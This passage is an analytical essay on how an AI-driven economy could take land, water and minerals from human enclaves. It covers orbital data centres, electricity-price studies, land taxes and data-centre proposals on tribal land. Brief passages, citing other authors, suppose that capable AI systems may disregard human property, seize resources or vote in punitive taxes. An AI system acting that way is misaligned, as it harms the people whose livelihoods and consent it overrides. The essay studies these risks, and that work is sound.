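AI computing is the first industry that companies have tried to move off the planet. An orbital data centre is a satellite that carries AI chips, powers them with solar panels and sends the results to the ground. Starcloud, an American start-up, put a high-powered Nvidia chip into orbit in November 2025 and then ran a language model on it, according to The Next Web. It planned a 200-kilowatt satellite for October 2026, with power at about $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. Large buyers on the ground pay about that much, so the main attraction is avoiding waits for grid connections, water shortages and planning disputes.

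On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's application for up to a million data centre satellites, called Starmind. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres in size. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Marcia Smith, 2026) gives the deadlines as one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Nine companies around the world have plans for orbital data centres.

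SpaceX has given different accounts of the economics. In its licence application, it predicted that space would offer the cheapest AI computing "within a few years", as Scientific American reported. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast that AI's economic centre of gravity would leave Earth within 30 to 36 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Issues Chilling 'Earth Deadline'*. But in its share prospectus, the company warned investors that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", as Reuters reported in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Neither the application nor the prospectus is neutral, since SpaceX wants the licence and the prospectus helps protect it from lawsuits.

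Independent engineering estimates support the cautious version. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculated that a satellite supplying its chips with one megawatt would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. A solar farm on the ground would need 100,000 to 200,000 square metres of land. The satellite needs radiators because it can shed heat in a vacuum only by radiating it. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so raising the radiators from 300 to 350 kelvin would cut their area by almost half, but would also make it harder to keep the chips cool.

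The panels, batteries and radiators of a data centre in orbit weigh about 29 kilograms per kilowatt, and the rest of the spacecraft brings the total to between 34 and 59. Infrastructure for a data centre on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Taking 40 kilograms per kilowatt as typical, Turyshev calculated that building and launching the satellite would have to cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match that. Launch alone on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket costs about $3,400 per kilogram, or $136,000 per kilowatt.

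The comparison leaves out running costs and the limited rate at which satellites can send data to the ground. Processing other satellites' data in orbit looks like a more promising early use than serving customers on Earth. Lighter designs could narrow the gap. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a satellite with chips placed between the solar cells and the radiator, which eliminates separate solar panels and much of the wiring.

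Launch capacity is further behind than cost. SpaceX plans to start deploying computing satellites as early as 2028 and aims to add 100 gigawatts a year. The company says this would take thousands of launches a year, according to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026). Starship, the large rocket that would carry the satellites, has reached orbit twice, and regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year for it. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes and each kilowatt weighed 40 kilograms, 145 launches would put up about 360 megawatts, a third of the computing power at Amazon's New Carlisle campus. On the same assumptions, adding 100 gigawatts would take 40,000 launches and 4 million tonnes of equipment. SpaceX has launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). Its estimate of thousands of launches implies much lighter satellites, much bigger loads or both.

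Canales compared four independent cost models and expects a pilot fleet at most. The models put orbital computing at about one and a half to more than three times the cost of computing on the ground. Canales once worked for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the launch figures come from SpaceX and the regulators. If those models are right, a tax like Moravec's would have to raise the cost of computing on Earth by at least half, and perhaps more than triple it, before orbit could compete.

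Even if completed, Starmind would spare little land. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, a million would supply 100 gigawatts, less than twice what the world's data centres used in 2025. Solar farms with that output would cover 10,000 to 20,000 square kilometres, the area of one or two enclaves the size of Lebanon. The satellites would also use minerals from Earth, because factories on the ground would build every satellite.

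Some of the harm from the satellites would reach people in an enclave, as would the waste heat of distant factories. One expert in CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (2026) expected the satellites to be visible "from everybody's backyard". Scientists also worry about what so many launches and satellites burning up would do to the upper atmosphere. The FCC ruled that the effects on astronomy and the environment lay outside its jurisdiction.

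### When the pressure would be greatest

Cheaper rockets would not be enough to move a fast-growing economy off the land, because launches use so much energy. A Starship burns very roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, or 500 megajoules per kilogram of payload. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a satellite would take nearly eight months to supply as much energy as its launch used. The thin-film system on the ground has an energy payback time of little more than ten days. Outsiders in a hurry would therefore cover the available ground with solar panels first. Space would be the better choice only when good land was scarce, when taxes or treaties kept industry off it, or when factories in space could build from local material.

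Those factories would take time to catch up. If a seed colony with one gigawatt of power doubled every 1.1 years, it would need about 25 years to match the 6 petawatts that film could supply on Earth. A colony that began with a terawatt, a thousand times more, would need about 14 years. Growth could be slower than on Earth, since cargo takes months to travel between asteroids, or faster if Earth kept sending machines. If an AI economy filled the unprotected land before it built up industry in space, using protected land could be its quickest way to grow for years afterward. An early start in space would shorten that period, so enclaves have an interest in outsiders building there before the unprotected land is full.

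Afterwards, the outside economy would give up a rapidly shrinking share of its energy by leaving people alone. The table shows that share for a protected tenth of the Earth's land, assuming it would otherwise be covered in thin-film solar panels.

| Energy use of the outside economy | Doublings beyond 6 petawatts | A tenth of Earth's land as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 petawatts | 0 | 10 per cent |
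| 190 petawatts | 5 | 0.3 per cent |
| 6,000 petawatts | 10 | 0.01 per cent |
| The Sun's whole output | 36 | a few parts in a trillion |

While the economy was still expanding through the solar system, it could gain more by building another solar collector than by breaking a treaty to take a strip of farmland. That would change once its collectors captured most of the Sun's light. Earth's share of that light would be tiny, but the nearest untapped star would be more than four light years away, and Yudkowsky's question of whether the shell of collectors would have a gap to let sunlight reach Earth would become a practical one.

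Builders might want the Earth's rock as well as its sunlight. A shell of satellites as heavy as Turyshev's, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would have about a third of the Earth's mass, and the asteroids could supply only about a thousandth of that. A shell of thin film would need less than a tenth of Mercury's mass, so better engineering could remove the need to dismantle the Earth for material.

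If industry in space kept doubling every 1.1 years, a colony that began with a gigawatt of power would reach the Sun's whole output in about 64 years, and one that began with a terawatt would reach it in about 53. Either could happen within the lifetime of someone born in an enclave when the colony was founded.

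## How demand turns into loss: buying, taxing and taking

Demand for an enclave's land, water or copper deprives the inhabitants only when richer users push the price beyond what they can pay, when a tax makes the resource too expensive to keep, or when somebody takes it without their free consent. The first of these, outbidding, is legal almost everywhere and requires no hostility towards the inhabitants.

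### How machines could price people out

Moravec described outbidding in his 1998 book *Robot*. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a wide readership by quoting it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, almost all of which died out within a few thousand years after slightly more efficient mammals arrived from the north over a land bridge. In a completely free market, he wrote, robotic industries would compete with one another "for matter, energy, and space, incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". He thought taxes could delay this, perhaps for a long time.

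The most a company will pay to rent a hectare is what the hectare's output sells for, minus the company's other costs of producing it. While similar land is plentiful, the company needs to outbid only the farmer. Once such land is scarce, companies bid against one another and the rent rises towards that maximum.

A present-day solar farm that averages 10 watts per square metre produces 876 megawatt-hours per hectare a year, worth about $52,600 at $60 per megawatt-hour. If panels, upkeep and finance take 90 per cent of that, the company could pay up to $5,300 a hectare in rent. A farmer who clears $500 a hectare could not match it. Thin film averaging 40 watts per square metre would earn $210,000, and if robots made the equipment so cheaply that costs took only half, the rent could reach $105,000.

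The world has roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. The rent on that plot would rise from $100 a year to about $1,050 with present-day solar farms, and to $21,000 with thin-film panels. Electricity might become cheaper as panels spread, which would lower these rents, but it would stay expensive if companies could profitably use more power than the available land supplied.

People might have little money to bid for resources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that about 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and that consumers can buy coffee mainly because they can earn wages. It distinguishes two outcomes of automation. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of the economy shrinks. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AI systems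 outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that serve only people. Some things that need little land, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could still be plentiful.

One reason for doubt is that owners of natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, a share that has barely changed (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*). But 5 per cent of a much larger economy is a much larger sum, and the amount of land stays the same. Suppose a household on a fixed income spends a twentieth of it on the land and energy used to produce everything it buys. If land and energy prices doubled every 1.1 years, in step with the economy, they would take up the household's whole income in under five years. Growiec and his co-authors therefore warn that a fixed basic income would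 quickly become irrelevant and suggest tying it to total output or capital.

Working for a living would not solve the problem, for the reason Yudkowsky gave against relying on comparative advantage. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Malthusian competition not as bad as it seems* gave the example of a person who needs one unit of raw material a day to survive and can turn a unit into one paperclip or two staples. If a machine could make twice as many of either product from the same unit, competing machine owners would bid the price of a unit up to nearly two paperclips, and the person would lose money on every unit they processed.

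### An enclave can be landlord and customer at once

Higher prices enrich people who own land or power stations and impoverish those who have to buy what these produce. The valley of fifty thousand people might be in both groups. Suppose it leases a tenth of its land, 5,000 hectares, to a solar company for $5,300 a hectare a year, and buys 500 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year from the outside grid. Then the price of electricity doubles. The company's equipment costs no more, so all its extra revenue could go to the valley as rent, but only if the lease allows the valley to renegotiate.

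| Yearly sums for the valley | Power at $60 per megawatt-hour | Power at $120, rent fixed | Power at $120, rent renegotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent received | $26 million | $26 million | $289 million |
| Electricity bill | $30 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Balance per inhabitant | −$74 | −$674 | +$4,580 |

A thirty-year lease at a fixed rent would therefore leave the valley poorer in a boom that should have made it rich. One defence is to take the rent as electricity. At the original price, the rent would buy about seven-eighths of the electricity the valley uses, and the inhabitants would keep getting that amount however expensive power became.

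Averages per inhabitant also don't show who owns the land. If 500 families owned the 5,000 hectares, the renegotiated lease would pay each family about $580,000 a year, while everyone else's electricity cost would rise by $600 per person. Renters might lose their homes to neighbours before any outsider made an offer.

### What data centres have done to power prices

Electricity should be the first resource for which AI companies outbid other buyers, and many Americans think this is already happening. *Rising Electricity Rates*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, cites polls in which the share blaming data centres for higher power prices rose from 28 per cent in summer 2025 to 53 per cent a year later. Researchers disagree about whether data centres are to blame.

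A large new customer can push electricity prices both up and down. Suppose a utility sells one terawatt-hour a year, has fixed costs of $100 million, mostly for plants and wires, and spends 3 cents per kilowatt-hour on fuel. It must charge 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds 20 per cent to sales, and the utility has to run more expensive plants, which raises fuel costs to 4 cents. Fixed costs are now spread over more sales and fall from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 8.3, so the price falls to 12.3 cents. But if the utility also had to spend $40 million a year on a new plant and power line, the price would rise to 15.7 cents.

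In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found that each 10 per cent increase in data centre capacity from 2015 to 2024 lowered average household electricity prices by about 0.4 per cent. Between 2019 and 2024, data centre growth lowered prices by 6 per cent for the average customer. Comparing states directly would mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect cheap power. The researchers instead used the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947, which helps to predict where data centres were built but, they argue, has no other connection to power prices once population and economic output are taken into account.

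The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor, although the result held up under a test designed for weak predictors. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that the power industry funds. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates* points out that the data also stop in 2024, when many grids still had spare capacity. If the AI boom collapsed, the remaining customers would have to pay the fixed costs of plants and lines that nobody else needed.

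Other studies found modest increases. MIT researchers used utility data from 2010 to 2024 to estimate that data centres had raised household electricity prices by 2.1 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The average effect across all customers was 5.6 per cent at investor-owned utilities, while cooperatives, which their customers own, showed no increase. A Harvard and University of Pennsylvania team linked 385 data centres to the prices of 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the centres added $5.40 per megawatt-hour to industrial prices and $1.70 to household prices. The team found a discernible increase from buildings that rent space to many firms, but not from the big technology companies' own sites.

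Forecasts for crowded grids are higher. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 planned projects in Texas that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 68 per cent of the increase from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. Letting developers build gas plants near the data centres cut the increase to 0.92 cents.

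The table converts these estimates into the monthly bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. When a study gives a percentage, the conversion uses the average American household price in July 2026, 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Estimate | Period | Change in the monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues, United States | 2019–2024 | about $11 lower |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, reported by Nordqvist | 2020–2025 | $1.70 higher |
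| MIT, reported by EconoTimes | 2010–2024 | about $4 higher |
| Zhou and colleagues, Texas | by 2030 | $16.40 higher |

Crowding matters in wholesale power markets because a little extra demand at a busy hour can bring in a very expensive plant, which sets the price for all. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) simulated American power markets hour by hour, switching on the cheapest available plant first. Gas units' running costs ranged from $14 to $558 per megawatt-hour. The March 2026 paper estimated that data centres had already raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 per cent and could raise them by 20 to 50 per cent by 2028. EconoTimes later reported revised figures of 6.9 per cent by 2025 and 12.3 per cent by 2028. The model doesn't let companies respond to high prices by building more plants, so it probably overstates the lasting effect.

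About half of the extra money paid to generators in the Dallas model is a transfer to plants that would have run anyway. An enclave that owned an old dam would gain, while one that bought all its power would lose.

The rules for sharing grid costs matter too. Cornell researchers estimated that data centres paid only 38 per cent of the $8.25 billion in grid costs that their growth caused in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Residents paid most of the rest, and the burden fell disproportionately on poorer rural households, as CBS News reported in *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). A rural enclave would most resemble those households.

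This evidence doesn't show data centres pricing people out of electricity. The largest estimated cost is about $200 a year for a household. But the studies that found falling or barely rising prices cover years when utilities could expand supply cheaply. Rhodium Group finds that growing demand has gone with lower prices nationally, but that proposed data centres have raised prices in the PJM region, a large power market in the eastern United States. The risk to an enclave therefore depends largely on whether outsiders can produce more of what it buys, as they can for now with electricity but not with land.

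### A tax based on what industry would pay

An enclave that buys little and never sells could still lose its land to a tax. The nineteenth-century American economist Henry George proposed taxing land at its unimproved value, which is what the site would be worth without its buildings or crops. The tax cannot reduce the supply of land, which is fixed. Economists from Milton Friedman to Joseph Stiglitz have endorsed the idea, according to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*. Owners who use their land productively can afford to pay, and holding land idle stops being profitable.

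A wheat field or a village green produces very little by the standards of an AI-driven economy. If a solar company would pay $5,300 a year for a hectare, and buyers expect a return of 5 per cent, the hectare is worth about $105,000. A 1 per cent property tax would come to $1,050, twice what the farmer earns from the land. At the thin-film rent, the hectare would be worth $2.1 million and the tax would be $21,000. An owner who could not pay would fall into debt, and the tax office could auction the land, probably to the company whose offers had raised its value.

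The same tax could instead fund a basic income. Growiec and colleagues list land and energy among the things worth taxing for this purpose, because owners cannot move land abroad and meters already record electricity use. The effect on an enclave depends on who gets the money and how much land the enclave has per person. The Earth has about 1.9 hectares per person, and the valley has one. If every country levied the 1 per cent tax and shared the proceeds equally among all people, and the valley's land were of average value, each inhabitant would pay $1,050 and receive about $1,950. In an enclave the size of Lebanon, also with fifty thousand people, each inhabitant would have 20 hectares, pay $21,000 and receive the same $1,950.

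People could hardly count on the government to give the tax revenue back to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have long needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and that this need helped produce schools and voting rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to people. If AI systems also voted, they could set the tax so high that only AI companies could afford it.

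Whether an outside government could tax an enclave depends on the enclave's legal status. A sovereign enclave would set its own taxes. An enclave inside a larger country would need a guarantee that also caps taxes, because a promise not to dam the river or mine the hills would not limit them.

### When outsiders buy, take or go elsewhere

Four quantities determine what an outsider would do about something that an enclave holds:

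- V, what the asset is worth to the outsider
- P, the price at which the holders would sell
- C, the cost of taking it, including force, lawsuits, damage and retaliation
- S, the cost of the best substitute

An outsider who cares only about cost chooses the cheapest of P, C and S, provided it costs less than V. The outsider buys the asset if P is lowest, takes it if C is lowest, and leaves the holders alone if S is lowest or if all three exceed V, because the asset is then not worth having.

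The table applies the rule to three of the valley's assets, in billions of dollars. The figures are illustrative, though some build on estimates given earlier. For example, the water figures convert the yearly cost of dry cooling, about $40 million for a one-gigawatt campus, into a lump sum at 5 per cent interest.

| Asset | V | P | C | S | What the outsider does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River water for a one-gigawatt campus | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | Buys the water |
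| Copper deposit of 5 million tonnes | 20 | No price accepted | 5 | 12 | Takes the copper |
| All 500 square kilometres, for solar panels | 5.3 | No price accepted | 3 | 0.6 | Builds elsewhere |

People in the valley could have charged more for their water, up to just under $0.8 billion, beyond which the campus would switch to dry cooling. Holders can charge no more than the lowest of V, C and S. For the copper, that limit is the $5 billion it would cost to take it, though the ore is worth four times as much. If its holders understood this, they might sell for $4.9 billion, and the public record would show a voluntary sale. Each inhabitant would be $98,000 richer, but the sale would not protect their consent, because they would have agreed to it under threat.

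In the copper case, a guarantee would be strong enough if it raised the cost of taking the ore from $5 billion to more than $12 billion, because the outsider would then mine elsewhere. The cost does not have to exceed the $20 billion the ore is worth. Anything that makes substitutes cheaper, such as aluminium wiring or better recycling, would also help protect the valley.

Solar land is safe in this example only because an outsider can buy 50,000 similar hectares elsewhere at about $10,000 each and run a slightly longer power line. Once panels had filled the other good sites, the substitute might cost more than the $3 billion needed to take the valley. The outsider would then take it, even though its inhabitants, treaty and defences had not changed. Industry in space could eventually limit the cost of substitutes, but probably not soon enough to prevent this.

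Force might also become cheaper and politically easier, because robots guarding a mine draw no wages and voters don't mourn them. A government could avoid most of the violence by passing a compulsory purchase law, paying compensation and describing the result as development. It could also persuade the other signatories to amend the guarantee. Either method counts as taking if the holders have not freely agreed, and would probably cost less than soldiers.

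The rule leaves out motives other than cost. An outsider might honour a promise because it was made, or seize land out of rivalry or spite. The rule also assumes that the outsider knows all four figures. An outsider who overestimates how easily the inhabitants would give in might start a seizure that costs both sides more than any sale.

### What survives a seizure

Seizing an asset may destroy part of its value. If the asset is worth V, a share k of that value survives, and force costs C, the outsider gains kV − C from taking it. The share that survives can therefore affect the gain as much as the cost of force does.

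Suppose a town has an engineering firm worth $20 billion, as much as the copper deposit. Almost all of the firm's value lies in what its staff know and are willing to do. If an outsider seized it, the best engineers would leave and the others would do as little as they could. With k at 0.2, the outsider would spend $5 billion to get $4 billion of value, a loss of $1 billion. The copper would lose hardly any value, because the ore is just as rich whoever digs it up. With k at 0.95, seizing the deposit would gain the outsider $14 billion after the same $5 billion cost.

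Sunlight and land would also keep nearly all their value after a conquest. A dam would keep most of its value unless the inhabitants wrecked it, and so would a refinery if machines could run it without the original staff. The council's power to approve permits would be worth nothing to a conqueror, who could ignore the council.

Skilled, willing people have therefore had some protection that owners of ore have lacked, but full automation would remove most of it. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, once AI can do every essential task, the share of income paid for human work falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to physical capital, such as robots and computers. Enclave residents who own few robots would be left mainly with land, water, sunlight and ore, which outsiders can use without anyone's cooperation.

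A few human skills might keep some value if outsiders wanted, for instance, songs, company or religious services from actual people. An enclave could sell these and lose little if outsiders broke off relations. But outsiders who wanted the copper would weigh the loss of this trade against the $14 billion at stake.

### Would an AI economy respect property?

The decision rule could overstate the danger, because an AI-driven economy would also run on contracts. Companies build factories only if they expect to keep them. On this basis, Assadi argues, including in *The case for AI property rights*, that AIs that own property would not rob people, for fear of being robbed next.

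This deterrent could be strong. Suppose the owners in the outside economy hold property worth $1,000 trillion, and seizing the copper leads each of them to see an extra one-in-10,000 chance per year of losing everything. If they discount future income at 5 per cent a year, the value of their property falls by about 0.0001 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2 per cent. That is $2 trillion, a hundred times the value of the copper.

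However, the loss is spread over all owners, while the outsider that takes the copper keeps the gain. Taking it for $5 billion saves the outsider $7 billion compared with mining elsewhere. An outsider that owned a thousandth of all property would bear only $2 billion of the loss and still gain overall, but one that owned more than 0.35 per cent would lose more than it saved. By this reasoning, a huge, diversified company or bloc is a safer neighbour than a small mining firm, unless the other owners punish the small firm. They would have good reason to, though each might prefer to leave it to the others.

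The estimate also depends entirely on the assumption that AIs would fear having their own property taken next. If AIs secured property only for those who still do useful work, as Filan suggested, they would see no extra risk to themselves from taking human property unless they expected to become obsolete. A single dominant system would also not have to fear being next.

Growiec and colleagues describe two outcomes without saying which is more likely. In a "dual" economy, AIs respect human property, and people and AIs both build up capital, although the human share shrinks towards zero. On a finite planet, people and AIs may then come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and AIs that are capable enough may disregard human ownership altogether. As people own less, the AI economy would lose less by changing the rules to exclude them.

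Even if everyone fully respected property rights, human enclaves could still lose resources through buying and taxing. In Moravec's scenario, robots push up prices without breaking any law, and a tax that forces a sale is also lawful. Property rights protect owners against seizure, but they don't protect tenants, and they allow owners under financial pressure to sell.

### Rules against selling, leasing and private plots

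Some enclaves might try to close those routes by restricting what their inhabitants can do with the land. Growiec and colleagues support a similar restriction for universal basic capital, a scheme that gives everyone a share in productive assets. They say nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate the shares, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. A person who sold a share in a bad year would have no income from it afterwards.

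A ban on selling land to outsiders, like the one in Tegmark's human-only zones, keeps an enclave from being sold off one farm at a time. It also protects owners from very persuasive buyers. But an outsider could get much the same control from a 99-year lease, or from a loan that gives the lender the land if the borrower fails to repay. A tax office could still auction land for unpaid taxes unless the guarantee forbade it. The ban also stops owners from selling when the alternative is seizure. In the copper case, people who could not sell would lose the ore and perhaps get nothing, when a sale might have brought them nearly $5 billion.

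Banning leases as well would keep outsiders off the land permanently, but the valley would have no rent to help cover rising prices for electricity and imported goods. Limiting leases to five or ten years and tying rents to the price of power would keep most of the income and let the inhabitants change their minds. Solar companies would accept short leases more readily if their panels lasted only a year, as thin film does. A dam or a mine takes decades to repay its cost, so its builder would want a longer lease.

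Shared ownership addresses the problem of the 500 families. A trust could hold all the land and give every inhabitant an equal share that nobody could sell. Everyone would gain from rising rent, and an outsider could not buy out one owner at a time. But the trust would also be a single body that outsiders could persuade, bribe or threaten, and a majority could vote to sell all the land. With one hectare per inhabitant and the thin-film price of $2.1 million a hectare, a family of four would receive $8.4 million from the sale.

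| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No sale of land to outsiders | Owners selling up one by one | Long leases, loans secured on land, tax auctions, seizure |
| No leases to outsiders | Outsiders occupying land for decades | Rising prices with no rent to meet them, taxes, seizure |
| Shared ownership in equal, unsaleable shares | A few families taking all the gains, or selling separately | A vote to sell, pressure on the trustees, taxes, seizure |

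A trust could require two four-fifths votes, ten years apart, before selling any land. That would protect inhabitants who wanted to stay from neighbours tempted by one very large offer, and would let children who were ten at the first vote take part in the second. It would also delay a sale that most people sensibly wanted, for example because the cost of taking the land was falling and the price they could get was falling with it.

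## Data centre proposals on tribal land in the United States

Rules like these are already being tested in the United States, where developers have been asking Native American tribes for sites for AI data centres. A tribe governs its land under promises from a much larger and richer society, as the people of an enclave would. One tribe has leased land to a developer, several have banned data centres, and others are still debating what to do.

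### Who controls a reservation

A reservation is land that a treaty, law or presidential order sets aside for a tribe. The tribe has its own government and courts and is exempt from some state and local laws there. But the federal government holds the legal title to most tribal land "in trust", meaning it owns the land on the tribe's behalf and has a duty to protect the tribe's interests. On a smaller amount of "restricted fee" land, the tribe or one of its members holds the title but needs federal consent to sell. Both types count as federal land, although the government often treats them separately from other such land because of its obligations to tribes, according to *AI Data Centers and Tribes*, a University of Oklahoma policy brief (Fitzpatrick, 2026).

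Outsiders cannot buy tribal trust land without federal consent, and counties cannot auction it for unpaid taxes because states and counties cannot tax it. An enclave could still lose the use of its land by leasing it. The Interior Department must normally approve a lease of trust land, but since 2012 a tribe whose leasing rules the department has accepted can approve business leases itself. Each lease can run for 25 years and be renewed twice for the same length. In February, the Navajo Nation (2026) approved a lease of 3.9 acres to a canyon tour company on those terms. A data centre developer with the same terms could hold a site for 75 years.

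A reservation can also include land that the tribe does not control. From 1887 the federal government split many reservations into private plots, and outsiders bought a large share of them. Tribes have little power over what non-members build on those plots. Congress can change any of these rules with an ordinary law, even those based on a treaty.

### Why developers want tribal sites

According to *AI's data-centre land rush reaches Native reservations* (Stan, 2026), tribes with a lot of land often have open space, water rights and access to power, and building on a reservation can bring tax advantages. In a checklist for tribes, the Department of Energy (2026) asks how many megawatts are available at a site now and which substations and transmission lines are nearby.

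Fitzpatrick suggested another reason in States Newsroom's *Developers eye Native nations, tribal communities for new data center projects*. She said the history of treaties and forced removals has probably left tribal lands less developed than other public land. The same history may explain why so many undeveloped mineral deposits lie on or near indigenous land.

Developers also hope to deal with one government instead of many. Ashley Leitka of Honor the Earth, an Indigenous-led environmental group, told States Newsroom that as cities tighten their rules, some companies hope tribes will be more lenient. The Payne Institute's *The Future of AI Runs Through Indian Country*, a commentary that favours tribal sites, puts permitting delays off tribal land at 3 to 10 years. But it cites a study in which an ordinary tribal energy project could need up to 49 federal approval steps. Building on tribal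 land is therefore faster mainly when the tribe runs the permitting itself.

### How many proposals there are

In July 2026 Honor the Earth was tracking more than 100 proposed data centres. Its director, Krystal Two Bulls, who is Oglala Lakota and Northern Cheyenne, had put the number between 103 and 160 in an interview Futurism reported in April. The proposed sites range from the Arizona desert to Montana and central Virginia, according to ICT, a Native news organisation. Traci Morris, who directs the American Indian Policy Institute at Arizona State University, called Oklahoma "ground zero". The state has 38 federally recognised tribes (Chen, 2026, *Big Tech is now targeting Native American land for massive data centers*).

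The count is a rough guide. Honor the Earth, which campaigns against these projects, builds its map partly from public contributions. The map also includes projects near tribal land, which no tribe can veto, so the number on land that tribes control must be smaller. But the map probably misses some projects that developers and tribal officials have agreed to keep secret.

### Colusa: a tribe that accepted

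The Cachil Dehe Band of Wintun Indians, also called the Colusa Indian Community, lives in California's Sacramento Valley. In March 2026 it agreed to lease several acres for an AI campus, with plans for more than 100 acres within 18 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *A Tribal Group in California Vies for a Piece of the AI Boom* (2026).

The tribe already had its own electricity supply, which is what developers find hardest to get. In 2003 its casino and homes had 50 to 60 power cuts, so it set up a company, Colusa Indian Energy, to build a microgrid, a small electricity network that can run without the main grid. A gas-fired plant and 1.5 megawatts of solar panels supply the network, which has not had an outage in 14 years. Microgrid Knowledge's *Tribe-Owned Developer Sees Economic Opportunities in Siting Microgrid-Powered Energy Park* (2026) reports that the campus will first run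 on surplus power from this 6-megawatt system. Colusa plans to add generators until the site has about 100 megawatts, a tenth of the computing power at Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The main grid might not connect the site for another three to seven years.

In return, the tribe expects rent, a share of the data centres' revenue, fees for grid services, and jobs. It plans to train members and hopes that some who have moved away will return. Its partner, the Texas developer Strata Expanse, will raise the capital, which should limit the tribe's losses if the AI boom ends early. Colusa plans a closed-loop cooling system, but that does not determine how much water the outdoor equipment will use.

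Colusa Indian Energy is now talking to 80 or 90 other tribes about building microgrids. Its chief operating officer, Ken Ahmann, told a federal webinar that such projects could bring tribes "potentially billions of dollars", according to Buffalo's Fire's *Federal officials encourage tribes to explore data center partnerships* (2026). He has a commercial interest in that forecast. He told Chen that Colusa shares other tribes' mistrust of corporations and wants to act as a "firewall" between tribes and corporations.

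A few other tribes run their own data centres, but these are far smaller than AI campuses. The Forest County Potawatomi opened a $33 million data centre on trust land in Milwaukee in 2013. The Navajo Nation's utility runs one at Shiprock, and the Hoopa Valley Tribe in California opened one for its broadband network in July 2026. Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026) lists all three.

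### The Seminole moratorium

In February 2026 Chebon Kernell, a council member of the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, learned from his wife that the next meeting's agenda included a nondisclosure agreement with a data centre developer. Kernell told Chen that there had been "no consultation, no conversation". He hastily called a public meeting, which drew dozens of opponents.

On 7 March the council voted 24 to 0 for a moratorium. It covers AI data centres and "any inquiries, discussions and/or developments" with companies that want to build a data centre of any size. Futurism described the halt as permanent, but Fitzpatrick and Turtle Talk describe it only as a moratorium. In October the council of the Cheyenne and Arapaho Tribes, also in Oklahoma, approved a ban with a fixed term of three years (Pablo 2026, *Cheyenne and Arapaho Tribes institute 3-year data center ban*).

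The Seminole council banned even discussions, which guarded against its own members as well as outsiders. A developer can begin with the consent of only a few officials, and a nondisclosure agreement can keep everyone else from objecting until the terms are settled. In *Demanding better conversations about data centers*, Trahant (2026) argues that no elected official should ever sign one. The Department of Energy's *Diligence Questionnaire* (2026), a list of questions for tribes to put to developers, includes whether the tribe must sign such an agreement. A drawback of a full ban on talks is that the council cannot find out what a developer would have offered.

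### The Northern Cheyenne ban

Montana attracts data centres with a cool climate and the seventh-lowest electricity rates in the United States, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Reservations refuse data centers, but some worry they’re missing out* (2026). On 6 October 2026 the Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council voted unanimously to ban data centres on its land with immediate effect, including any project already under way.

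The council's resolution calls data centres "contrary to the health, general welfare, resource protection, and sovereign interests" of the tribe. It applies to tribal employees and to "any person or entity" that tries to advance a project. To stop developers from avoiding the ban by relabelling their plans, it also covers server farms, cloud campuses, cryptocurrency mines and similar facilities. *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026) reported that the council cited the strain on water and the risk of higher utility bills.

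The ban almost did not pass. A 2025 version stalled when the tribe ousted its council, and the new vote followed a year of political turmoil that had closed the tribal capitol over safety concerns. Opponents were also concerned about nuclear projects. Honor the Earth's *No Data Centers on Native Land* describes proposals for a nuclear site, uranium enrichment and nuclear waste storage on Northern Cheyenne territory, and says that a massive data centre was driving them.

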